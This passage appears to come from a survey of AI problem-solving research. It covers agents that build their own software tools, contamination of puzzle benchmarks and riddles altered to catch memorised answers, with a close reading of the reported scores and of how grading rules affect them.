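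Knowing several methods is useful because the first one sometimes fails. A solver that knows only the formula B − A − 2C will fail every attempt at an extinction problem, which that formula can't solve.

Suppose one solver has a single method that works on 80% of problems, and another has three methods that each work on 60%, with independent failures. On one attempt, the first solver does better. With three attempts, it still solves 80%, while the second solves 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, by trying a different method each time. This advantage disappears if all three methods fail on the same problems. It also requires a way to tell which attempt worked, such as a program's tests. Without such a check, the single 80% method is the better choice.

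There is good reason not to demand variety in a solver's first answers, but the solver may still need another method if the first one fails. Independent samples mostly show which method a model usually uses. GPT-4o gave fewer than three distinct answers in ten, but it could find others when it had to avoid repeating itself. A more useful test would record whether a model changes its approach after its usual method fails. The Connections game does something like this when it rejects a group of four words, and GPT-4 Turbo often used its remaining guesses on small changes to the rejected group.

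## Agents that build their own software tools

When an agent's usual method fails, it can sometimes write a program to complete the task and keep the program for next time. In ordinary tool use, by contrast, the agent receives a list of functions, picks one and fills in its inputs. For example, an agent might have a function that returns the temperature in a given city on a given day. It can get yesterday's temperature in Lisbon with one call, but no supplied function returns last week's average. The agent can call the function seven times and calculate the average itself, or write a new function that does both.

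### From noticing the need to reusing the tool

Suppose an agent has to solve a long series of water-jar problems and has no function for them.

| Step | What the agent should do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the need | See that the same kind of calculation keeps coming up | It works out every problem from scratch, or builds something it already has |
| Specify inputs and outputs | Take any number of jars and a target, and return the pourings | The tool accepts only three jars, so it can't handle a problem with five |
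| Write the code | Search the possible pourings, shortest first | The program crashes or gives wrong answers |
| Test it | Try varied problems, including one with no solution | The tests resemble the examples too closely to reveal a mistake |
| Store it | Save it with a clear name and description | The agent can't find it later |
| Reuse it | Recognise a new jar problem and pass in the right numbers | The agent ignores the tool, or enters the target as a jar |

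Testing is especially important when agents build their own tools, because an agent can build the Einstellung effect into a program. A tool that always returns B − A − 2C passes every test based on Luchins's practice problems. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, it measures out 9. The agent will discover the flaw only if it tests the tool on a problem that the formula can't solve.

Stored tools also become harder to use well as the collection grows. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews an experiment with stored "skills", packages of instructions or code that an agent can load. The experimenters chose 38 combinations of task and model in which every skill had helped. When they enlarged the collection to 202 skills, the success rate fell by 21 percentage points, apparently in large part because the models picked the wrong skill. Some of the fall may be due to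 chance, because the experimenters selected cases where the skills had done well and may have used those same runs as the baseline.

### Three early systems

In *CREATOR*, Qian, Han and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write a general tool for a problem, decide how to apply it, run the program, and correct any errors. They tested this method on two existing mathematics benchmarks and on a new one, Creation Challenge, which has about 2,000 questions that existing tools don't directly solve.

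| Method on Creation Challenge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 32.7% |
| Writing a program for the one problem, with error correction | 62.0% |
| CREATOR | 63.8% |
| CREATOR, told what the tool should do | 67.2% |
| CREATOR, also told its inputs and outputs | 75.7% |

Most of the gain over reasoning in words came from writing a program. Making the program a general tool added only 1.8 points, while giving ChatGPT hints about the tool's purpose, inputs and outputs added another 11.9. ChatGPT seems to have had more trouble specifying the right tool than writing it. Qian and colleagues report that CREATOR beat the other methods by a large margin on all three benchmarks, but for this benchmark they use CREATOR's score with hints, which the other methods didn't get.

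Another experiment tested tool reuse on 100 groups of three questions that share a method but have different stories, such as three businesses choosing how much to produce. Accuracy was 63.0% when ChatGPT made a new tool each time and 78.3% when it could reuse a correct tool from another question in the group. Reuse helped in 39 groups and hurt in two. An agent working alone might gain less, because it has no answer key for checking which of its tools are correct.

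Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, had one model make tools and a cheaper one use them. GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three solved examples, tested it on three more, and packaged it with instructions. GPT-3.5 then used the function on 240 new problems of the same type. This worked about as well as having GPT-4 use the tools too, and cost much less.

Cai and colleagues also describe a dispatcher, a third model that performs the first step in the table by checking whether a stored tool fits each incoming problem. If none does, a strong model or a person solves the problem, and the system saves it until there are enough similar problems to build a tool from.

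*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, an agent that builds tools from code scientists have already published. It receives a description of the task, a link to the code, and the required inputs with an example of each. It installs the software, writes a function, runs it on the example, and keeps repairing it until the result looks plausible. ToolMaker correctly implemented 12 of 15 mostly medical tasks, as judged by more than 100 tests. Installing research software is often difficult, but the agent didn't have to notice that a tool was missing or decide what inputs the tool should take.

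### Tool-Genesis

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the specification to the agent. The benchmark uses 86 existing servers, which here are programs that offer tools to language models through a common format called the Model Context Protocol. The servers contain 508 tools, for purposes ranging from file management to travel. The benchmark excludes servers that need private accounts or are hard to run safely.

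The tested model receives a plain-language description of what is needed, but not the original code or interface. It must decide which tools to offer, write an interface that gives each tool's name, inputs and description, and then write a working server.

Language models wrote and screened most of the benchmark's 2,150 tasks, and three graduate-level reviewers checked the material. The benchmark also includes 9,441 tests of individual tools, many recorded from runs of the original servers.

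Scoring has four levels:

1. **Format and launch.** The list of tools must follow the required format, and the server must start and respond. The program tries to start each server three times.
2. **Interface.** The new tools' names and inputs are compared with those of the originals. If the original server has one tool for searching holiday listings and another for showing a listing's details, a model that writes only the search tool gets 1 for precision, 0.5 for recall and 0.67 overall.
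3. **Behaviour.** The tests compare each tool's output with the expected output. A harder version adds invalid inputs and edge cases.
4. **Usefulness.** Another model, always Qwen3-14B, attempts the tasks with the new tools and with the originals, and an LLM judge scores both attempts.

Keeping the same solver at the fourth level means that a model can't make up for poor tools by being good at using them.

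Xia and colleagues tested fourteen models in two ways. In the direct condition, the model wrote everything in one pass. In the repair condition, it had up to ten steps to run its code and fix errors. All scores in the table are out of 1.

| Model and condition | Server starts | Interface | Behaviour | With edge cases | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
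| GPT-5.1, repair | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, direct | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, repair | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, direct | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, repair | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The low direct scores in the table may come mainly from servers that didn't start, although Xia and colleagues conclude that even the best models struggle to write precise interfaces in one pass. The interface score is never much lower than the share of servers that start, probably because a server that doesn't start gets zero for its interface too. If so, GPT-5.1's interfaces scored about 0.91 on the servers that did start, with or without repair. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from almost no working servers to nearly all of them within ten steps, so many of its errors must have been easy to fix.

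After repair, the models usually offered roughly the right tools, and most of the loss occurred because those tools often didn't return the expected results, especially for unusual inputs.

Half of the behaviour score depends on whether the output has the same field names as the expected output, and half on how similar the two texts are, so the score isn't the share of tools that work. A weather tool that reports 12 degrees instead of 21 gets at least half marks if its field names match. A correct tool that labels a field "cost" instead of "price" loses marks, even if the description didn't specify which word to use.

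The usefulness score is harder to interpret. Its published formula is

(1 − score with original tools) / (1 − score with new tools).

If the originals score 0.9 and the new tools 0.6, the result is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. But the smallest Qwen3 model, whose servers never started in the direct condition, scored exactly 0. The formula gives 0 only if the original tools were perfect on every task, and then every other model would score 0 too. So the published scores must follow some other rule, perhaps with an automatic zero for servers that don't start. The paper's text also disagrees with its table in places, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's score with edge cases after repair is 0.73 in the text and 0.26 in the table.

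There don't seem to be published Tool-Genesis scores for models released since March 2026. Another recent benchmark, SciEvo, covers 925 sets of scientific tools, but according to Xia and colleagues, it doesn't require the agent to write the interfaces.

### Which comparisons can credit the tool

An agent's score alone doesn't show whether a program it wrote was useful. An agent that writes a jar-solving program and then gets 70% of its problems right may have ignored the program, or might have been just as accurate without it. An agent with a low score may have written a good program but entered the wrong numbers.

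Running the same agent on the same problems without the tool it built shows how much that tool adds. Running it with a reference tool written by an expert shows how much a good tool could add. If the agent scores 60% with no tool, 70% with its own and 90% with the reference, its tool provides a third of the improvement that the reference does. If it scores 70% with the reference too, a better tool probably wouldn't help, and the remaining errors have other causes.

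The agent without the tool should also get a similar amount of time or computation. Otherwise, gains from the extra effort spent building and loading tools can be mistaken for gains from the tools. In another study that Zhang reviews, a web agent with no stored routines was allowed 15 steps instead of 10 and received shortened descriptions of web pages. It matched or beat three systems that learn routines as they work, often while using fewer tokens overall.

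SkillsBench, a recent benchmark, includes both comparisons, though for skills rather than only for software. Skills that people had prepared for each task raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In the three setups where models wrote their own skills, they did worse than with no skills. Tool-Genesis compares new tools with the originals but doesn't report how its solver does without tools.

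A tool also has to work on tasks that its maker hasn't seen, because a program can contain the answers to its examples. Cai and colleagues check for this with 240 new problems per task, but each task covers only one type of problem. Researchers tested Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, more broadly by checking whether the programs it had collected in one world were useful in another.

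### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose making a tool takes an agent 40 units of work and using it on a problem takes 1, while solving a problem directly takes 5. Solving n problems then takes 40 + n units with the tool and 5n without it.

| Problems | Cost with the tool | Cost of solving directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 5 |
| 5 | 45 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 11 | 51 | 55 |
| 200 | 240 | 1,000 |

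The tool breaks even at ten uses and saves 4 units on every use after that.

An attempt to build a tool can also fail. If it succeeds with probability q, and the agent otherwise goes back to solving problems directly, the expected break-even point is 10/q uses. That is 12.5 uses at ToolMaker's success rate of 80%, and 40 uses at a rate of 25%. This assumes that the agent can tell when its tool is faulty. If it can't, the harm from wrong answers could far outweigh the tool's savings.

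Waiting for evidence of demand has a drawback too. Cai and colleagues' method needs six solved examples before it can make and test a tool. If the agent solves those six directly, it uses 30 units before it starts building, and the break-even point moves from ten problems to sixteen. But waiting also keeps the agent from using 40 units to build a tool for a problem that never comes up again.

Suppose an agent knows that 200 jar problems are coming, has instructions to keep total resource use down, and could write the program. If it works out every answer by hand, it has missed an alternative. Working by hand is good judgement when there is only one problem. As with the search for a shorter pouring, the agent should be judged on the saving it could expect, so an agent with good reason to expect three problems was right not to write the program, even if 200 arrive.

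Cost isn't always the right criterion for deciding whether to build a tool. If a task is impossible without one, building it is worthwhile the first time. In other cases, building a tool is a mistake. Wölflein and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to classify pathology images and trained a standard image-recognition network. Specialists would have used an existing model made for such images. If the criterion was accuracy and the agent could have found those models, it missed an alternative by building its own.

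Neither TM-Bench, the set of tasks on which Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker, nor Tool-Genesis can detect either mistake, because both tell the agent to make a tool. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) points out a similar gap in tests of ordinary tool use, many of which assume that the agent should call a tool when it might do better to answer directly. A benchmark could test the decision to build a tool by giving an agent the same kind of problem either once or fifty times, stating the number and the costs in advance, and checking whether it builds a tool only when there are fifty problems.

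### Invention or ordinary programming?

The tools in these studies are mostly conventional. For Cai and colleagues' six tasks, GPT-4 used standard algorithms, such as sorting words or trying every possible order. For a puzzle about the order of five objects, it wrote a program that tries all 120 arrangements, which works well but takes no unusual idea.

Qian and colleagues found that ChatGPT made three kinds of tools without special guidance. It adapted an existing function, chained several together, or wrote one function that relied on another. The researchers take this as evidence that creativity is an emergent ability of language models. But their example of the first kind is a function that looks up temperatures and averages them, which most programmers would consider routine.

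Tool-Genesis requires more design, since the model has to turn a loose description into a set of tools that work together. However, the original servers have all been built already, and a model's interface scores higher the more closely it matches theirs. The main failures are ordinary software faults, such as servers that don't start and tools that mishandle unusual inputs. The benchmark mostly tests software engineering, so a low score is weak evidence about whether a model could think of an unusual tool.

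A test of invention would need a problem that the obvious program can't solve. A fairly close software equivalent of Duncker's box would be to ask an agent which of several texts are most alike when the only relevant function it can use compresses files. Compression removes repetition, so two similar texts compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone. The agent could build a tool that measures similarity from compressed file sizes. To test for functional fixedness, researchers could give some agents the function under the name "compress file" and others the same function under a neutral name, with a description of what it does to repeated text. If the second group found the solution more often, the function's usual purpose probably kept some agents in the first group from seeing its other use.

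## Remembered answers: contamination and altered puzzles

Programmers have known for years that file compression can measure how alike two texts are, so an agent that solved the compression problem might have remembered the trick instead of inventing it. Contamination of the training data can inflate scores on any benchmark, but it is a particular problem for tests of insight. An insight puzzle is hard only until the solver has the idea, and the idea is usually short and easy to remember. Someone who has heard that the tack box can serve as a shelf will solve Duncker's candle problem at once, with the same answer as someone who worked it out.

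Psychologists can ask people whether they already know a puzzle. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave riddles to 100 people at Princeton University and discarded eight of the 600 answers because the person had seen the riddle before. The study's nine language models solved 84.9% of the ordinary riddles, compared with 50.5% for people. However, the researchers kept the models' answers even to riddles the models could recite, so the comparison is between models that knew many of the riddles and people who mostly didn't.

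### Copies, discussions and familiar types

When a benchmark copies an existing puzzle, a model may have memorised the puzzle and its answer. This is a serious risk for BRAINTEASER, whose original puzzles come from riddle websites.

A model may instead have been trained on a discussion of the answer. For example, someone might write online that the trick in the cowboy riddle is the horse's name, without quoting the riddle. A search of the training data for the riddle's wording would miss that post. Escape games have the same weakness, because players publish walkthroughs.

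A model may also have learned the type of puzzle. After training on enough riddles in which a word that looks like a day turns out to be a name, it may try that reading on an unpublished riddle. People do this too. A correct answer is then weaker evidence of insight, because the solver applied a familiar trick and didn't have to discover one. This isn't contamination in the sense used here, since the training data contain neither the problem nor its answer.

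Most ways of detecting contamination look for copied test items, and a few can also detect discussions of those items. It is much harder to rule out that the training data included other puzzles of the same type, because that would require a type of puzzle nobody has published.

### Asking a model to recite the riddle

Fascendini and colleagues tested for copied items by giving each model the first 40% of each riddle's words and asking for the rest word for word. A much shorter beginning often doesn't identify the riddle, and a longer one leaves little to predict except stock endings such as "How is that possible?" They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on a measure based on the longest sequence of words it shares with the original.

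Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 13 of the 30 riddles, GPT-5.4 recited nine and Qwen3.5 recited one. All nine models recited a well-known riddle whose answer is an echo. Reciting a riddle is strong evidence that its text was in the training data, since a model can't work out the exact wording by reasoning. Failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the text was absent. Qwen3.5 paraphrased many of the riddles closely and solved 73.5% of them. The test also doesn't detect whether a model learned the answer from a discussion of the riddle.

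Models that recited more riddles also solved more of them (rank correlation 0.88). This doesn't prove the models solved the riddles from memory, because a more capable model may be better at both reciting and solving.

### Sorting puzzles by date

A model can't have memorised a puzzle written after its training data ended. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check for contamination in puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles they know the answers to. Other users compete to solve each puzzle, and the person who posted it marks the correct answer. The archive has 30,526 questions from May 2014 to June 2026. Removing questions that moderators had closed or that had no accepted answer left 23,777 puzzles, including riddles, ciphers, wordplay, logic problems and mathematics. A third have an image in the question.

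Of these puzzles, 254 date from 1 May 2026 or later, after the training cutoffs (the dates when the training data end) that developers state for six of the nine models in the study. The main results come from a smaller set of 255 text puzzles, only 56 of which are that recent. The models received each puzzle as posted, with any hints from its author. A program compared their answers with the gold answers, and an LLM judged those that didn't match exactly.

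| Model | All 255 puzzles | From 2020 or earlier | From May 2026 or later | Drop in points | Cutoff before May 2026? | Puzzles without a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 | Yes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6.0 | No | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.9% | 63.6% | 56.0% | 7.6 | Yes | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.7% | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10.1 | Yes | 26 |
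| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 7.7 | Yes | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.1% | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.5 | No | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18.4 | Yes | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.8% | 49.7% | 33.9% | 15.8 | No | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3% | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10.0 | Yes | 1 |

Every model did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. Contamination could explain this pattern, because people have had years to copy and discuss the old puzzles. The newer puzzles could also be harder, or the drops could be due to chance if they are small enough.

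### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model solves 80% of 200 old puzzles and 70% of 50 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = √(0.0008 + 0.0042) ≈ 0.071.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 14 points. The observed gap is 10 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −4 to 24 points. The result is consistent with no memorisation or with memorisation accounting for a quarter of the model's old score.

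Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 new puzzles. Even with unlimited old puzzles, the margin would only fall to about 13 points, while using 117 new puzzles instead of 50 would reduce it to 10.

GPT-6.1 Sol's result is very close to this example, with a drop of 10 points and a margin of about 14. Only Grok 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 dropped by more than twice the standard error. Anthropic and xAI give June 2026 as the cutoff for Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so these two models may have seen the new puzzles. Sonnet 5 is therefore the only clear case.

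Nine drops out of nine are not much stronger evidence than any one of them, because all nine models attempted the same 56 puzzles and they tend to fail on the same ones. Sharma and colleagues found that, of the 193 puzzles for which every model had a result, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% overall but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol failed. If the 56 new puzzles happened to be hard, all the scores would fall together.

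### Newer puzzles may be harder

A larger sample would shrink the margin of error, but the cause of the gap would remain unclear. People who write puzzles for a site with twelve years of archives may have to look for more obscure ideas. Deveci and Ataman (2025) likewise argue in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* that when scores drop on a new benchmark, it may be harder, or contamination may have inflated the scores on the old ones.

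The three models with June cutoffs might have seen the new puzzles, yet their scores dropped by 15 points on average, compared with 11 for the six models that couldn't have seen them. If contamination explained the whole gap, the three should have dropped less. This suggests that greater difficulty accounts for at least part of the gap. The evidence is weak, because the drops varied widely between models and a puzzle posted in May may not have reached the training data of a model with a June cutoff.

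In a separate run on more puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 52.6% of 749 puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 43.1% of 130 from 2021 to 2024. All of these puzzles predate the model's training cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain the 9.5-point drop. Either the later puzzles are harder or fewer copies of them exist. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing old and new puzzles that took the site's human solvers about the same time.

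Another check is to withhold information that the solver should need. On 100 puzzles with images, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.5% with the image and 28.1% without it. A model that solves a visual puzzle without the image may be remembering the answer. But without images, GPT-6.1 Sol did no worse on the newest puzzles (31.6%) than on the oldest (25.5%), so Sharma and colleagues conclude that the text was sometimes enough. The newest puzzles yielded only about six correct answers without images, which is too few to rule out some recall.

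Removing hints is a similar test, since a model that remembers the answer shouldn't need them. Without hints, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on 38 puzzles fell from 55.3% to 44.7% (four puzzles), and Claude Opus 5.5's score on 40 puzzles fell from 50% to 35% (six puzzles). These drops suggest that the models weren't answering all the hinted puzzles from memory.

### Unsolved puzzles and missing answers

At least one of the nine models solved 91% of the 193 shared puzzles, and all nine solved 26%. Of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol failed, the older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18, the most of any model, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 12. When one model solves a puzzle that a generally better one fails, the better model may have missed an alternative it could have found, or the other model may simply have seen the answer before.

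No model solved the remaining 17 puzzles. Only three of them are riddles, although the shared set has 75, and several of the 17 hide a message in how the puzzle is presented. One of the three riddles describes something that is gone before you know it, yet goes on and on. The gold answer is "Pi/pie", but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both answered "time", which seems at least as good. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the site's puzzles have more than one valid answer, so models may have given valid answers to some of the 17 that differ from the gold answers.

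The published scores make slow models look better because they leave out puzzles on which a model exceeded the ten-minute limit per call, and these tend to be the ones it finds hardest. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 each exceeded the limit on 20 puzzles. When Sharma and colleagues reran some calls that had failed earlier, they recovered 12 results for Kimi K3 and 26 for Grok 4.7. The added results lowered Kimi K3's score from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok 4.7's from 55.0% to 50.6%, both measured against an earlier set of gold answers. These drops imply that Kimi K3 had solved only about three of its 12 recovered puzzles and Grok 4.7 about four of its 26.

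The ranking depends on how the missing answers count. If they all counted as wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 would fall to 57% and Kimi K3 to 55%, both below GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a result for every puzzle and scored 60%.

Missing results can also hide a drop on new puzzles. Kimi K3's published score of 53.5% on the 56 newest puzzles is possible only if it answered 23 out of 43 correctly, so it apparently has no result for the other 13. Counting those 13 as failures would lower the score to 41% and more than double the drop from its published score on the old puzzles.

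### Connections puzzles from after the cutoff

High scores on older Connections puzzles could also come from contamination rather than real ability. To check, the FlagEval team at BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, tested models on 31 puzzles that the *New York Times* published from 1 May 2025 onwards (*FlagEval Findings Report*, 2025).

OpenAI's o3 averaged 91.1% over four attempts at each puzzle. The FlagEval team tested the version from April 2025, so it can't have seen the answers. GPT-5 scored 94.4% when set to reason at length and 8.1% when set to reason minimally. The model had presumably memorized the same material in both settings, so reasoning must account for most of the difference. The team concluded that Connections had become too easy to separate the best models, which is consistent with the near-perfect scores on Mazur's benchmark.

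The check has limits. With 31 puzzles, the margin of error on GPT-5's score is about 8 points, and the team didn't test the same models on a matched set of older puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro's 96.8% comes from a single run, several months after some of the answers had appeared online. The team also notes that it avoided only copied items. A model may still have learned from hundreds of earlier Connections puzzles how the setters hide their groups, as a regular player does.

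### Changing a famous riddle

Researchers can alter an old puzzle so that the remembered answer is wrong, rather than wait for new puzzles. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) gives three conditions for a fair alteration. The new puzzle should look much like the old one, need the same kind of reasoning at about the same difficulty, and have a single, different answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) similarly changes numbers or constraints in 25 classic puzzles so that the reasoning stays the same but the answer changes. BRAINTEASER's context reconstructions keep the trick but change the setting.

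Fascendini and colleagues altered all 30 of their riddles to remove the difficulty. In one well-known riddle, six people each take one of the six eggs in a basket, yet one egg is still in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. The altered version has five people, so one egg is left because nobody took it. The original answer would leave two eggs in the basket.

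| Solver | Riddles it could recite | Original riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| People | Not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, although people found them much easier. In 90.8% of their errors, the models looked for a trick where a plain reading was enough. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Greater ability can't easily explain both effects, so together they are better evidence of recall than the first alone.

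Gemini 3.1 Pro is an important exception. It recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones. A model that has memorized a riddle can evidently still solve an altered version. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, and some of them might do better with it.

Reasoning at length doesn't remove the problem, though. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, simplified 97 famous puzzles, and the reasoning model o3 solved 87.6% of the originals but only 74.2% of the simplified versions. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The simplified version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. The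 reasoning model o1 correctly answered that this is possible, but it worked through the remainder argument from the original puzzle and never mentioned pairing purple with yellow.

To test whether models were unable to solve the easy problems, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the problems with a new story. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet.

| Model | Original puzzle | Simplified puzzle | Simplified puzzle with a new story |
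|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better with the new story, so resemblance to the famous text must have caused some of the failures, but not all of them. All the models in the table except o3 still scored lower on these supposedly obvious problems than on the hard originals. They may have recognised the type of puzzle even when the story was about football fans.

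*Misguided Attention*, by the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), is probably the best-known public collection of altered puzzles. It contains slight variations of famous riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments, which a model should solve as written. SourcePulse's summary, *MisguidedAttention*, lists the Einstellung effect among the failures the project is meant to expose. The studies by Malek and by Fascendini are more useful for measuring that effect because they also report how the same models did on the unaltered puzzles.

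### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, varied a simple problem that had no well-known answer when they began. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and tested every model on each version at least 30 times.

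Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, and most of the other models were below 40%. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4, for example, was nearly always right on one version and nearly always wrong on another, although the two differed only in their numbers.

As a control, Nezhurina and colleagues asked how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1, and the models did well on every version. The models could therefore handle the numbers and count Alice as a girl, but they didn't reliably include her when counting her brother's sisters.

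Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved nearly all the original versions but did badly on an unpublished variant with both Alice and a brother called Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into the model's training data. A month is a short time for that to happen, and the variant may also be somewhat harder. To show that leakage could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most versions of the original, but the model still failed on the variant.

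Reasoning models did better, but their accuracy still varied a lot between versions of the puzzle. On a variant about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time. One smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 0.3% on this variant. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% on three variants and their scores varied little, although contamination can't be ruled out. The study includes no models from 2026, so it can't show whether current ones still have this weakness.

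### Memory, habit or a guess about the question

When a model answers that the fifth person took the basket, it may have recalled the famous answer. It may instead show an Einstellung effect, in which long practice on riddles has trained it to look for a trick and that habit blocks the plain reading. Or it may have treated "five" as a typo for "six".

That assumption is often reasonable. In *Share your AI prompt that stumps every model*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one user says people don't usually check familiar text for changes because they don't expect a trick. He often mistypes requests to ChatGPT and is glad that it answers what he meant. If, for example, 80% of the people who write "five" in the egg riddle do so by mistake, then 80% of them want the famous answer. In a benchmark, every alteration is deliberate, so the famous answer is always wrong.

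Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that looking for a trick is rational if nearly every riddle in the training data has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this question needed one. That criticism is fair if a model never detects the change, but much less fair if it detects the change and treats it as a typing error. Their results don't distinguish these two cases.

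Some anecdotal evidence counts against the typing-error explanation. Another user in the Hacker News discussion reports that people who have missed a change reread the question and correct themselves, while ChatGPT usually repeats its answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth. "Permanently infertile" is unlikely to be a typing error, and the model took the words into account before overriding them, which looks more like an Einstellung effect than simple recall.

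A better test would use three kinds of question: the altered famous riddle, a newly written question that sounds like a riddle but has a plain answer and no famous original, and the altered riddle with a note that the wording is deliberate. The table shows what to expect if only one explanation is true.

| Explanation | Altered famous riddle | New question in riddle style | Altered riddle with the note |
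|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Einstellung effect | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Guess that the user made a slip | Wrong | Right | Right |

The note might help just by making the model read more carefully. A control group should therefore get a sentence of the same length telling the model to read carefully, without mentioning the wording. If the note and the control sentence help equally, the model had probably overlooked the change.

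The scoring should also accept the most helpful reply to a question that seems to misstate a famous puzzle, which is to answer the question as written and then mention the famous version. Fascendini and colleagues asked for "one definitive answer" and told the LLM judge to mark a response wrong if it gave more than one, so a model that answered both questions would have received no credit.

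## How graders and reference answers change the score

An instruction to accept only "one definitive answer" determines in advance which responses can earn credit. Every benchmark involves choices like this, and they can make grading too strict or too lenient. If a grader accepts only a single gold answer, a good solution that nobody foresaw counts as wrong. This may have happened when two models answered "time" to the riddle whose gold answer was "Pi/pie". But a response may earn credit just by sounding plausible if the grader can accept anything that seems to work, like GPT-4's plan to strengthen a rusted pipe with duct tape.

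Both errors are a particular problem for tests of unconventional solutions, because designers are least likely to list these solutions and graders have the least practice judging them.

### Matching the words

Alavi Naeini and colleagues scored the links that models named for the *Only Connect* walls by exact match, shared words (ROUGE-1) and similarity of meaning (BERTScore). These three measures can give very different results.

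| Gold answer | Response | Exact match | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Types of trees | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Thames bridges | Bridges in London | 0 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Chaucer characters | Medieval occupations | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

ROUGE-1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that occur in the gold answer and the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the response. For the response "Bridges in London", these shares are 1/3 and 1/2, so the score is 0.40.

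Alavi Naeini and colleagues suggest that a response scoring at least 0.5 on ROUGE-1 or BERTScore is probably correct. "Bridges in London" scores below 0.5 on both, although the programme accepts small deviations and might well allow it. Word matching can also accept wrong answers. For "English cricket captains", a real link from the programme, the response "English football captains" would be wrong but would score 0.67 on ROUGE-1 because it shares two of the three words.

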